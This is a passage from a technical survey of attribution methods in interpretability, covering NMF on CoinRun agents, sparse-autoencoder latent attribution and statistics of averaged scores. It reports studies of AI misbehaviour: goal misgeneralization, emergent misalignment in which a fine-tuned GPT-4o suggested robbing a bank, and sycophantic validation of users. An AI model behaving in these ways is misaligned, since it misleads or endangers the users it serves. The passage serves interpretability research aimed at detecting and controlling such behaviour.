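For their main analysis, they fitted NMF to the *attributions* instead. With only four directions, this picked out the things that matter for finishing a level: buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and, in the fourth direction, the agent or an enemy moving right.

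### Fitting to activations or to attributions

According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, factorizing activations shows what the network detected, factorizing gradients shows what would change its output, and factorizing attributions shows what produced the current output. NMF on activations, like PCA, may use directions for a common feature that hardly affects the output, such as the end of a platform, while NMF on attributions gives that feature little weight.

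Hilton and colleagues compared their four attribution directions with the first four of the 16 activation directions. Those four activation directions matched two kinds of wall, the display of the character's speed, and the left end of a platform. The comparison favours attributions, but NMF itself doesn't rank its directions, so the first four may not be the best four activation directions. *FACE* (2025) describes a compromise that factorises activations but adds a term that penalises factors that change the classifier's predictions.

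Attributions can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow, so Hilton and colleagues split each row in two. A row of scores (3, −2, 0) becomes (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and both go into the table. One direction can then describe a feature whether it raises or lowers the value. However, the split removes the information that the 3 and the −2 occurred together. If an object always raises the value through one channel and lowers it through another, it may end up as two directions. Putting the negative parts in extra columns would keep both scores in one row, but would double the table's width to 64.

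A direction fitted to attributions is also not necessarily useful in activation space. Suppose two channels always have activations of (1, 1) and the output's response to them is (10, 1). NMF finds the direction (1, 1) from the activations but (10, 1) from the attributions. In this study the difference was small because nearly all of each direction lay on a single channel, and for a single channel, projecting the scores gives the same result as attributing to the projected activation. The method therefore mostly amounted to selecting which of the 32 channels to look at. In a network that spreads each feature over many channels, researchers would have to choose between the two operations.

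Pooling is risky here too. Two shaded squares in the top left corner of the frame show the character's speed, and the direction that detects coins also responds to one of them when the character is running right at full speed. Summing this direction's scores over the whole frame would mix credit for coins with credit for the speed square, so the totals for two frames could match for different reasons. Pooling the corner separately would avoid this.

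### Explaining failures and editing the network

The agent fails about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues examined some of these failures frame by frame. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which has no memory, jumped towards it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

They also looked for frames where the value function changed without good reason. At one point it rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame, and the attribution showed that the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin. At another point it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. In such frames, much of the attribution often fell outside the chosen directions. NMF gives every frame equal weight, so rare frames have little influence on the directions, even though they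 may be the ones a researcher most needs to explain.

Hilton and colleagues picked these cases by hand. As a quantitative test, they edited the network so that later layers could no longer read a given direction $v$. They multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which removes the component along $v$ from every activation vector. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that it failed, by cause.

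| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was expected to increase. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right may have the same cause, since enemies can turn around. These results are stronger evidence than a heatmap because they show that the agent's actions depend on these directions, even though the attributions explained only the value function.

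The edits didn't make the agent completely blind to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them, compared with 12.76% for the edited agent when they were visible. The network must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws, so a low score on the buzzsaw direction doesn't show that they had little effect on the output.

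NMF returns directions for any network, whether or not those directions mean anything. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of them judged whether eight features from each agent were interpretable. On average, they judged 20% of the features interpretable for agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. Over the same range, the share of unseen levels that the agents completed rose from about 63% to 99%. The ratings were subjective, and for one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

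### Moving the coin

In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) describes an agent that was trained on such levels and then tested with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent published by Hilton and colleagues did the same, although the coin had received positive attribution in its value function on ordinary levels.

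Hilton and colleagues had already noted that attributions are hard to interpret when objects always appear together. If the value should rise by 2% at the end of a level, a network can add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or 3% for one and −1% for the other. Both give the same output on ordinary levels, so credit for the coin on those levels doesn't show that the agent would pursue a coin elsewhere.

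jbkjr and Langosco next applied the NMF tools to the modified levels. The coin generally no longer received positive credit. The directions had also changed. One direction had clearly matched coins on ordinary levels, but now several directions mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive, and got a clearer answer by plotting the value estimate over one playthrough. It rose far more when the agent was about to reach the end wall than when it saw the coin.

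### Why the directions should stay fixed

Hilton pointed out in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post that they had used the modified levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. The coin direction might still have received some attribution on those levels, but too little for the method to select it.

Suppose the average size of the attribution on ordinary levels is 3 for coins, 2 for walls and 1 for buzzsaws, and that on modified levels only the figure for coins changes, to 0.5. A researcher who keeps the top two directions for each set gets coins and walls on the ordinary levels, and walls and buzzsaws on the modified ones. Coins would also drop out if their attribution were zero. If the researcher instead chooses the directions on ordinary levels and applies them to both sets, the results show that the attribution for coins fell from 3 to 0.5.

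Refitting also changes what the coordinates mean. If the new fit mixes coins with buzzsaws, none of its coordinates corresponds to the old coin direction, so subtracting an attribution vector under one fit from a vector under the other is meaningless. Groups fitted to a single photograph have the same problem.

Fixed directions also help explain why a score fell. A direction's score is its coefficient times the output's response to that direction. Hilton noted that the coin direction's score could fall in the new levels because the early layers activate it less, or because the later layers respond to it less. In the first case, the network doesn't recognise the coin in its new place, while in the second it recognises the coin but gives it less value. Comparing the coefficient and the response separately would distinguish the two.

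Directions fitted to familiar inputs may miss features that appear only in unfamiliar ones. Credit for such features goes into the remainder, so researchers should report its size for both kinds of input. If the remainder is much larger for the unfamiliar inputs, they can also fit a second set of directions to those inputs and apply it to both kinds.

Hilton raised two further doubts. First, the modified levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the speed display in the corner, so the published agent faced more than a change in the coin's position. Second, the patches that match a direction most strongly are extreme examples, so most of them may contain coins even if the direction gives coins only a small weight. The mixed directions may therefore have had less to do with coins than they seemed to.

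*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the final version of the study, used direct tests instead of NMF. The tests compared the value function's output on 950 images, with and without a coin, at different stages of a level. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, while the value was much higher at the end of the level. Gradient maps of the pixels had suggested only that the end wall was more important than the coin, and did not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

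They also let the agent pass through the end wall. The value function was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 trials. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Attributing the value function couldn't have revealed this, so comparing how an agent acts on two sets of levels requires attributing its policy.

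The result is solid. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level then found them anywhere.

### Contrasting two classes

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) use NMF to find what a group of images has in common. For each class, they take up to 60 images that the network assigns to it, correctly or not. They compute attributions at a hidden layer with DeepLift, which passes differences from a baseline image back through the network, and use SmoothGrad to average the scores over 20 noisy copies of each image. They then average over channels to get one weight per position, set negative weights to zero, and multiply each position's activation vector by its weight. Finally, they factorize the weighted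 vectors from all the images together into six directions.

The table that goes into NMF therefore contains weighted activations, not attributions. The weights emphasize some positions over others, but each weight scales all the channels at its position equally. If the activations at a position are (5, 1) and the response is (0, 2), only the second channel contributes to the output, but the weighted vector still points mostly along the first. So a direction can include irrelevant features that occur at the same positions as relevant ones.

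The directions were tested by finding the image patch that best matched each one, stacking the six patches into a single picture, and giving it to the network. If the directions contain enough information for the network to identify a class, it should assign the picture to that class. The following results are for ResNet-50 over all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Layer | Patches from any image | Patches only from images the network assigns to other classes |
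|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| An earlier layer | 56.3% | 30.0% |

The second column is more convincing. For "basketball", the network recognised a picture made from patches of images it had labelled as a balloon, a racket, volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. The gap between layers is harder to interpret because the patches were 74 pixels wide for the last layer and only 32 for the earlier one. The test also can't show how much the attribution weights helped without a comparison with unweighted activations.

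Passing the test shows that six features are enough to produce a label, but each image of the class may not use all six. Herdt and Otero Baguer discard the coefficients that would show how much of each direction an image contains. Each class also has its own directions, as in most of the DRSA tests, so scores can't be compared between classes.

Separate explanations of two classes can be too similar to tell the classes apart. For a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to images, the patches for Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies both showed noses, eyes and ears. The model assigned the malamute patches together a probability of only 0.14 for "malamute". To contrast the breeds, Herdt and Otero Baguer trained a linear classifier to separate the two classes' activation vectors, then weighted each position by how far its vector lay on the malamute side. The model assigned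 the new patches a probability of 0.50. They included grass and the tops of human heads, which have nothing to do with a dog's breed.

They checked the second of these by pasting a person into 60 images that the network labelled as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and the average probability of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. A black patch of the same shape lowered both slightly. The pasted person came from an image labelled as a malamute, so something else in the crop might have contributed, but the result supports the suspicion that the network uses people as evidence.

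Later layers may not use the difference that a linear classifier finds between two sets of activations. When Herdt and Otero Baguer moved activations along the classifier's direction, the robust network switched to the other class, with an average probability of at least 0.1, for 79.5% of the class pairs they tried. The ordinary ResNet-50 switched for 34.3%.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, directly attribute the difference between two logits, such as "beagle" minus "English foxhound". They fit ten NMF directions to a class, keep them fixed for new images, and apply integrated gradients to the coefficients. One direction was important for "beagle" but much less so for the difference, because it raised both logits. Another shifted the difference towards "English foxhound", although it was one of the ten fitted to "beagle".

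Across 202 class pairs, removing the two directions with the highest contrastive scores changed the difference between logits more than removing two random directions. Visser and colleagues caution against relying on the exact size of the scores, because NMF reconstructs the activations imperfectly. However, they found that the ranking and signs of the scores held up when they removed directions from the original activations.

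They worked at the last layer before the classifier, where a given change in the activations has the same effect on the output for every image. Because coefficients can't be negative, a direction there always favours the same class. Finding a feature that supports "beagle" in one photograph and "foxhound" in another would require an earlier layer.

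## Attributing behaviour to sparse-autoencoder latents

The image experiments attributed either a named class's logit or an agent's value estimate. With language models, researchers often want to explain a behaviour, such as giving malicious advice, that can appear in any wording and in response to many prompts, so they have to combine attributions from many texts.

Scores for input tokens are hard to combine across prompts. The twelfth token may be "money" in one prompt and a comma in another, so the average score for position twelve is meaningless. Grouping scores by word only works for words that recur, and the same word can matter for different reasons. Every token has the same set of sparse-autoencoder latents, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing can average each latent's scores over tokens and prompts. This also reduces noise from particular word choices. Neurons are shared across tokens in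 the same way, so the case for using latents depends on whether they are better units of analysis.

### From mean ablation to a score

Let $C$ be a completion that shows the behaviour, and let $L$ be its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives $C$ after the prompt. At a middle layer, prompt token $t$ has activation vector $a_t$. Let $\bar a$ be the average activation vector over a large set of prompts, and let the unit vector $d$ be the latent's direction.

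Mean ablation resets the activation along $d$ to its average value and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ unchanged:

$$a_t' = a_t - \bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d\bigr)\,d$$

If this raises the loss, $C$ has become less likely, so the latent was helping to produce it. Measuring the change directly takes a separate forward pass for each latent at each token. With two million latents and a prompt of 100 tokens, that is 200 million passes.

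A first-order Taylor expansion replaces them with an estimate. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at $a_t$, a small change $u$ in the activations changes the loss by about $g_t\cdot u$. Substituting the change made by mean ablation gives

$$L(a_t') - L(a_t) \approx -(g_t\cdot d)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d\bigr)$$

One backward pass gives $g_t$ for every token, and each score then takes two dot products. The score is gradient times activation along a direction, with the average activation as the baseline. The minus sign is there because a higher loss means a lower probability. For example, if $g_t\cdot d$ is −0.5 and the activation is 2 above average along $d$, the score is 1. Resetting the latent would raise the loss by about 1, which divides the probability of the completion by about 2.7.

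The gradient alone would find latents that *could* make the completion more likely, even if they are inactive in the prompt. Multiplying it by the activation favours latents that did contribute. For this reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions sampled from the model. The latents' directions overlap, so the scores count some contributions more than once. This makes them better for ranking latents than for dividing the log-probability among them.

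The estimate is only accurate if the gradient stays nearly constant between the actual activation and the average. This fails for log-loss when the model is almost certain of a token. Suppose there are two possible next tokens and one latent raises the log-odds of the first from 0 to 6, giving it a probability of 0.998. The loss is almost flat there, so the estimated rise in loss from resetting the latent to its average is 0.015, while the actual rise is 0.69. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest integrated gradients or LRP for such cases, but use the simple formula themselves.

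### Comparing two completions of one prompt

Many latents that make a malicious answer more likely are unrelated to malice. Some help the model write grammatical English, and others keep it on topic. To remove their influence, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a second completion $C'$ of the same prompt that doesn't show the behaviour, and subtract its attribution.

A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are the same whichever completion follows. Only the gradients differ. With $g_t'$ as the gradient for $C'$, the difference is

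$$-\bigl((g_t - g_t')\cdot d\bigr)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d\bigr)$$

This is the attribution of $\log p(C) - \log p(C')$, much as Visser and colleagues attribute the difference between two logits. A latent that raises the log-probability of both completions equally gets a score of zero. Suppose three latents have these scores:

| Latent | Malicious answer | Acceptable answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
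| English text | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Medical topic | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Outrage | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The outrage latent ranks last for the malicious answer alone but first by the difference.

Subtraction removes only what the completions share. If one malicious answer mentions a hospital, averaging over many pairs will dilute the effect. But if malicious answers are usually blunter or shorter than acceptable ones, averaging won't remove the scores of latents for bluntness or brevity. The method also scores only the tokens of the prompt, so it misses any feature that first becomes active while the model is writing its answer.

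Pairing probably also reduces the problem of flat loss. Since the model sometimes gives each answer to the same prompt, it can't assign a probability near 1 to its choice at every point where the two answers diverge.

### Two case studies

The first case study concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the model on incorrect advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

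To find latents responsible for the change, Wang and colleagues compared the average activations of 2.1 million latents before and after this training. They kept the 1,000 that had increased most and tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations at every token. The latent with the strongest control over misalignment, which they called "toxic persona", ranked tenth by increase in activation. A large increase therefore helps to identify candidates, but the latents that increase most don't always have the most effect. The method also requires two closely related models, one with the behaviour and one without.

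Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed attribution differences from a single model, which had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions, each pair from one prompt, and kept the 100 latents with the largest average attribution difference. To see what the latents represented, they looked up the vocabulary tokens closest to each latent's direction. These included "outrage" for the first latent, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth.

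They then tested causation separately by steering. They subtracted each direction in the misaligned model to see if misalignment fell, and added it in a separate, aligned model to see if misalignment rose. GPT-5 graded the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models.

The second case study used a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The procedure was the same, with 148 pairs of completions.

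In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution than by activation difference could steer the model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The test used new answers produced under steering, not the completions used to compute the scores. The result is still not very surprising, since attribution differences use labelled examples of the behaviour, while activation differences reflect everything that training changed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse when training teaches a model many behaviours at once.

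### The "provocative" latent

The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both case studies. It also steered a model towards each behaviour more strongly than any other latent in either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The tokens closest to its direction include "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt". In ordinary web text, it is most active on long political arguments. Steering with it produces aggressive and often violent rhetoric, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

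Noticing that the two behaviours had a latent in common required shared coordinates. Two different measurements agree, which is good evidence that one direction contributes to both behaviours. In each model, the direction favoured the undesirable completion over the acceptable one, and adding it to a model without the behaviour produced more of that behaviour.

It is weaker evidence that the two behaviours have a common cause, because adding a direction shows that it can produce a behaviour, but not how much of the original behaviour depended on it. Researchers could measure that dependence by resetting the latent to its average in each misaligned model and seeing how much of the behaviour remains. Misalignment also seems to arise in several ways. Wang and colleagues identified ten latents that could each increase misalignment in GPT-4o and suppress it in the misaligned versions.

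The latent may also affect both grades through tone. A grader is likely to count violent rhetoric as misaligned and over-the-top agreement as undesirable validation. If the undesirable completions in both sets were more dramatic than the acceptable ones, a latent for dramatic writing could rank first in both, even if the content of the two models' answers had unrelated causes. Repeating the analysis on pairs with equally calm wording would help separate tone from content. As with the shape and colour detectors, two different computations in earlier layers could also activate the same latent.

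### Whether attributions predict interventions

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas steering and ablation often make large ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how well the gradient's prediction holds for larger changes. They used one autoencoder each for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

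They start from the problem behind the earlier "beach" direction. If two units always have equal activations, the recorded activations and outputs can't show which one the output depends on, but the gradient can.

Attribution was almost exact for small steps. Guo and colleagues moved the activation at the last token by a quarter of a standard deviation along each of 380 directions. The attribution had the right sign every time, and the median ratio of actual to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in each model. This mainly confirms that the gradients were correct, because steps this small typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

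A more useful step size is one maximum activation, the largest value that a latent reached on the test prompts. The latents tested were those that a statistical importance test had linked to each task. At this step size, the attribution had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of them, depending on the model, and was wrong by more than half its size for 4% to 24%. At five times the maximum activation, it was wrong by more than half for 65% to 74%.

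The ranking of latents also got worse as the step size increased. Guo and colleagues counted how often each score identified the latent with the largest steering effect, over 28 combinations of model and task. Choosing at random would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28.

| Steering step | Attribution | Importance test | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 3 | 2 |
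| 1 maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 maximum activations | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 maximum activations | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The importance test and the regression slope, which use only activations and outputs, did about as well as chance at every step size. Attribution did far better for steps up to the maximum activation, but lost most of its advantage at five times the maximum.

These figures may be optimistic for steering in one direction, because Guo and colleagues measured half the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each step. Suppose the output changes by $x + x^2$ when the activation moves by $x$. The gradient at zero predicts that a step of 1 changes the output by 1 when added and by −1 when subtracted, but the actual changes are 2 and 0. Half their difference is 1, which matches the prediction even though both individual predictions are wrong.

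Guo and colleagues also removed single latents by setting their coefficients to zero. The gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. It predicted the size well on GPT-2 and Llama, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97, but less well on the Gemma models, at 0.60 and 0.57. These ablations remove only what the latent's own coefficient contributes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's formula resets everything along the latent's direction, including what overlapping latents contribute, so the accuracy may not carry over exactly to their formula.

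Adding up the predicted effects of removing individual latents can give a wrong prediction for removing them together, even when each individual prediction is accurate. Guo and colleagues removed two sets of ten latents on the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". The summed predictions were that the answer's log-probability would rise by 0.18 standard deviations for one set and 0.32 for the other, but it fell by 0.14 and 0.07.

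Attribution was still a good way to choose sets of latents. In 24 of the 28 combinations, removing the sets it chose had a larger effect on new prompts than removing sets chosen by the difference in average activation between high- and low-scoring prompts. The case studies compared two models rather than two groups of prompts, but this result also favours attribution. Attribution's sets had a larger effect than those chosen by the statistical importance test in 23 of the 28 combinations, though its average advantage over that test could have been due to the choice of tasks.

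This makes the steering step essential for the case studies. Changing the character of a whole answer may require steering well beyond the range where the gradient is accurate, so some latents with strong effects may not appear among the top 100.

### Neurons against latents

A dictionary of two million latents takes a lot of compute to train and leaves an error term, so it is worth using only if it offers something that neurons don't. In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using the pairs of singular and plural phrases described earlier. The output is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other verb.

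They ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs, kept the top $k$ and set all the others to their average activations. They then evaluated this selection on 40 new pairs with two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that the top $k$ units preserve, relative to a baseline where every unit is set to its average, and should be 1. Completeness is the share that remains when only the top $k$ units are set to their averages, and should be 0.

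Earlier comparisons had favoured latents partly because of which neurons they used. The MLP, the part of each transformer block that processes each token separately, computes many hidden activations and then combines them into a shorter output vector. Earlier work used the entries of the output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations and got similar results with about 100 times fewer units. They attribute this to the nonlinear function that the network applies to each hidden activation separately, which gives the axes of the hidden activations a special role. The output vector is a weighted sum, so its axes have no such role.

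With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents. Relevance patching (RelP) closed the gap. It multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between the two phrases by a modified gradient:

$$s_j = \bigl(a_j(x) - a_j(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial a_j}(x)$$

Here $x'$ is the contrasting phrase and $\tilde f$ is a simplified copy of the network that gives the same output for $x$. The copy applies the LRP rules described earlier, such as freezing the attention weights, and freezes the nonlinear part of the activation function at its value for $x$. RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is similar to the number of latents needed.

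Individual neurons can also play the same role across inputs. Arora and colleagues studied how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a neuron in layer 23 that helps the model name a capital. Changing the neuron's activation made the model answer most of the questions with the state instead of the capital.

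These results weaken the case for latents as the default coordinates, but they don't make latents unnecessary. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task with fixed templates, whereas someone comparing completions for malice doesn't know in advance which few neurons to expect. A small circuit may also be hard to read. For the Dallas question, the method found 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 that had especially meaningful descriptions. Latents may still be easier to name, as Marks and colleagues found in a smaller model.

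### Learning the ranking

Gradient scores rank units without checking how well the top-ranked ones work together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the ranking for that purpose. Each unit $j$ has a score $s_j$, initially zero. At each training step, the method picks a random budget $k$ and gives every unit a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c_k), \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = k$$

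The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the weights sum to $k$. A unit with weight 1 keeps its own activation, a unit with weight 0 takes its activation from a contrasting input, and the others get a blend of the two. The method then adjusts the scores so that the model's output shifts further towards the correct answer. A larger budget raises every weight, so units kept at a small budget are also kept at a larger one.

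After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the scores would on average be a version of integrated gradients that is shifted to have a mean of zero and gives the most weight to the middle of the path. Later steps compute gradients with low-ranked units already mostly replaced, so the scores can reflect how units interact.

Arora and colleagues compared the methods on four agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the share of units they kept from 0.1% to 100% and summarised the results with two measures. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share kept. Compactness is the fraction of cases in which the model still prefers the correct answer, averaged so that small circuits count more. The table shows averages over the eight tasks.

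| Method | CPR, latents | Compactness, latents | CPR, neurons | Compactness, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1.13 | 0.45 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.20 | 0.57 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Matryoshka, all budgets equally likely | 5.83 | 0.47 | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, small budgets more likely | 3.73 | 0.58 | 3.90 | 0.62 |

Matryoshka attribution has by far the highest CPR, but a circuit that reproduced the full model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. Higher values mean that the reduced model favours the correct answer much more strongly than the full model does, because the method has removed units that oppose that answer. This is useful for finding units that promote an answer, but the opposing units are also part of how the model handles the input.

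Integrated gradients beats the default version of Matryoshka attribution on compactness for both kinds of unit. The version trained mostly on small budgets is only slightly better than integrated gradients, so the extra training helps little if the goal is a small set of latents that preserves the answer. The larger gain comes from replacing gradient times activation, the type of score used in the OpenAI case studies, with integrated gradients.

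Neurons did at least as well as latents with every method in the table. Since the dictionaries have more latents than the MLPs have neurons, the same percentage of units is also a smaller number of neurons than of latents. These results agree with the earlier neuron study, but the evidence for RelP is more mixed. When Arora and colleagues tested it on whole attention heads and MLPs, its average CPR was 0.72, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps. Letting gradients pass through the attention weights raised RelP's score only to 0.85. AttnLRP, a related method with different rules for attention, reached 1.32, but on individual neurons it was less compact than integrated gradients (0.54 against 0.60). RelP's success on neurons in agreement tasks therefore doesn't justify preferring LRP methods everywhere.

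Matryoshka attribution learns one score per unit for a whole dataset, so it can't replace gradient scores for comparing inputs. Its scores also don't add up to the output, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every weight unchanged. Researchers could use it to choose which latents or neurons to keep, then compute each input's attribution vector over those units with integrated gradients. This selection may drop units that matter for only a few inputs, as any average can.

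## What an average attribution shows and hides

Besides hiding rare units, an average over inputs can hide units whose effects change sign across inputs, and it can describe a pattern that no single input follows. Other summaries of the same attribution vectors reveal some of these problems.

### Four summaries of a set of attribution vectors

Let $r_{nj}$ be the score of unit $j$ for input $n$, and let $r_n$ be the whole attribution vector of that input. For $N$ inputs, the mean, the mean absolute value and the variance of unit $j$'s scores are

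$$\bar r_j=\frac1N\sum_n r_{nj},\qquad m_j=\frac1N\sum_n |r_{nj}|,\qquad v_j=\frac1N\sum_n (r_{nj}-\bar r_j)^2$$

The average pairwise cosine similarity compares whole vectors:

$$\bar c=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n<n'}\frac{r_n\cdot r_{n'}}{\lVert r_n\rVert\,\lVert r_{n'}\rVert}$$

A unit's mean score measures how much it adds to the output on average. If every input's scores sum to its output, the mean scores sum to the average output. The mean absolute value measures how strongly a unit affects the output in either direction, and the variance measures how much its contribution differs between inputs. The average cosine summarizes in one number how similar the pattern of scores across all units is from input to input.

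Suppose a unit's attribution is +2 on half the inputs and −2 on the rest. Its mean attribution is 0, the same as for a unit whose attribution is 0 on every input. Either the mean absolute value (2 versus 0) or the variance (4 versus 0) would distinguish the two units.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, avoid such cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging when they look for the important components of a language model. But then noise doesn't cancel either. If a unit's true contribution is always 0 but each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average absolute value is about 0.8.

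Effects can also cancel within one input. A component may raise the output directly but lower it by a similar amount through later layers, and a small error in the gradient estimate can then hide the component. Kramár and colleagues address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting scores.

Different patterns of attributions can also have the same mean when no score is negative. Each row of this table describes a large set of inputs, half with the first vector and half with the second.

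| The two vectors | Mean | Variances | Covariance | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1, ignoring the zeros |

In the second row, both units contribute equally on average, but every input uses only one of them. The variances show that the scores differ between inputs, but they don't distinguish this row from the third, where the units always contribute together. The covariance does, but for 512 channels there are more than 130,000 variances and covariances, too many to read.

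An average cosine similarity of 0.5 doesn't establish that there are two groups either. For example, any two of the vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Finding the groups mixed together in an average requires clustering the vectors.

Mixtures like the second row occur in language models. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, scored the connections between components of GPT-2 small on 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts written from several templates. They selected the most important connections for each prompt, called its circuit. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An average over all the prompts would mix two sets of connections that the model rarely uses together.

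### Scaling and sampling

Inputs with large outputs dominate an unscaled mean of attribution scores. Suppose one input has an output of 1 and scores of (1, 0) for two units, and another has an output of 10 and scores of (0, 10). The mean is (0.5, 5), which makes the second unit look ten times as important. Dividing each vector by its output first gives a mean of (0.5, 0.5). The unscaled mean divides the average output among the units, while the scaled mean gives each unit's average share of the output.

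Dividing by the output works badly when large contributions nearly cancel. Scores of (5, −4.9) sum to 0.1, so the scaled vector is (50, −49), which would dominate almost any average. Dividing by the vector's length instead gives about (0.71, −0.70). It also provides a fast way to calculate the average cosine. If $\bar u$ is the mean of the vectors after scaling them to length 1, then

$$\bar c=\frac{N\lVert\bar u\rVert^2-1}{N-1}$$

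For 10,000 inputs, this replaces about 50 million pairwise comparisons with one average.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the scaling. If 90% of the inputs have scores of (2, 0) and 10% have (0, 2), the mean is (1.8, 0.2) and the average cosine is 0.82. If the inputs are split equally between the two, the average cosine is 0.5. The model is the same in both cases, so part of its apparent consistency comes from the dataset. When the kinds of input are known in advance, it is safer to summarise each kind separately and then combine the results with stated weights.

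In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a mean score as an estimate of the average over all the inputs a researcher could have sampled. They measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they used a gradient approximation instead.

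Even with this much variation, the mean for one unit can be estimated well. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 independent inputs give a standard error of 10% of the mean. But researchers often keep only the highest-scoring connections, so small errors can change which connections near the cutoff they keep. When Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled their datasets, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. This index is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings.

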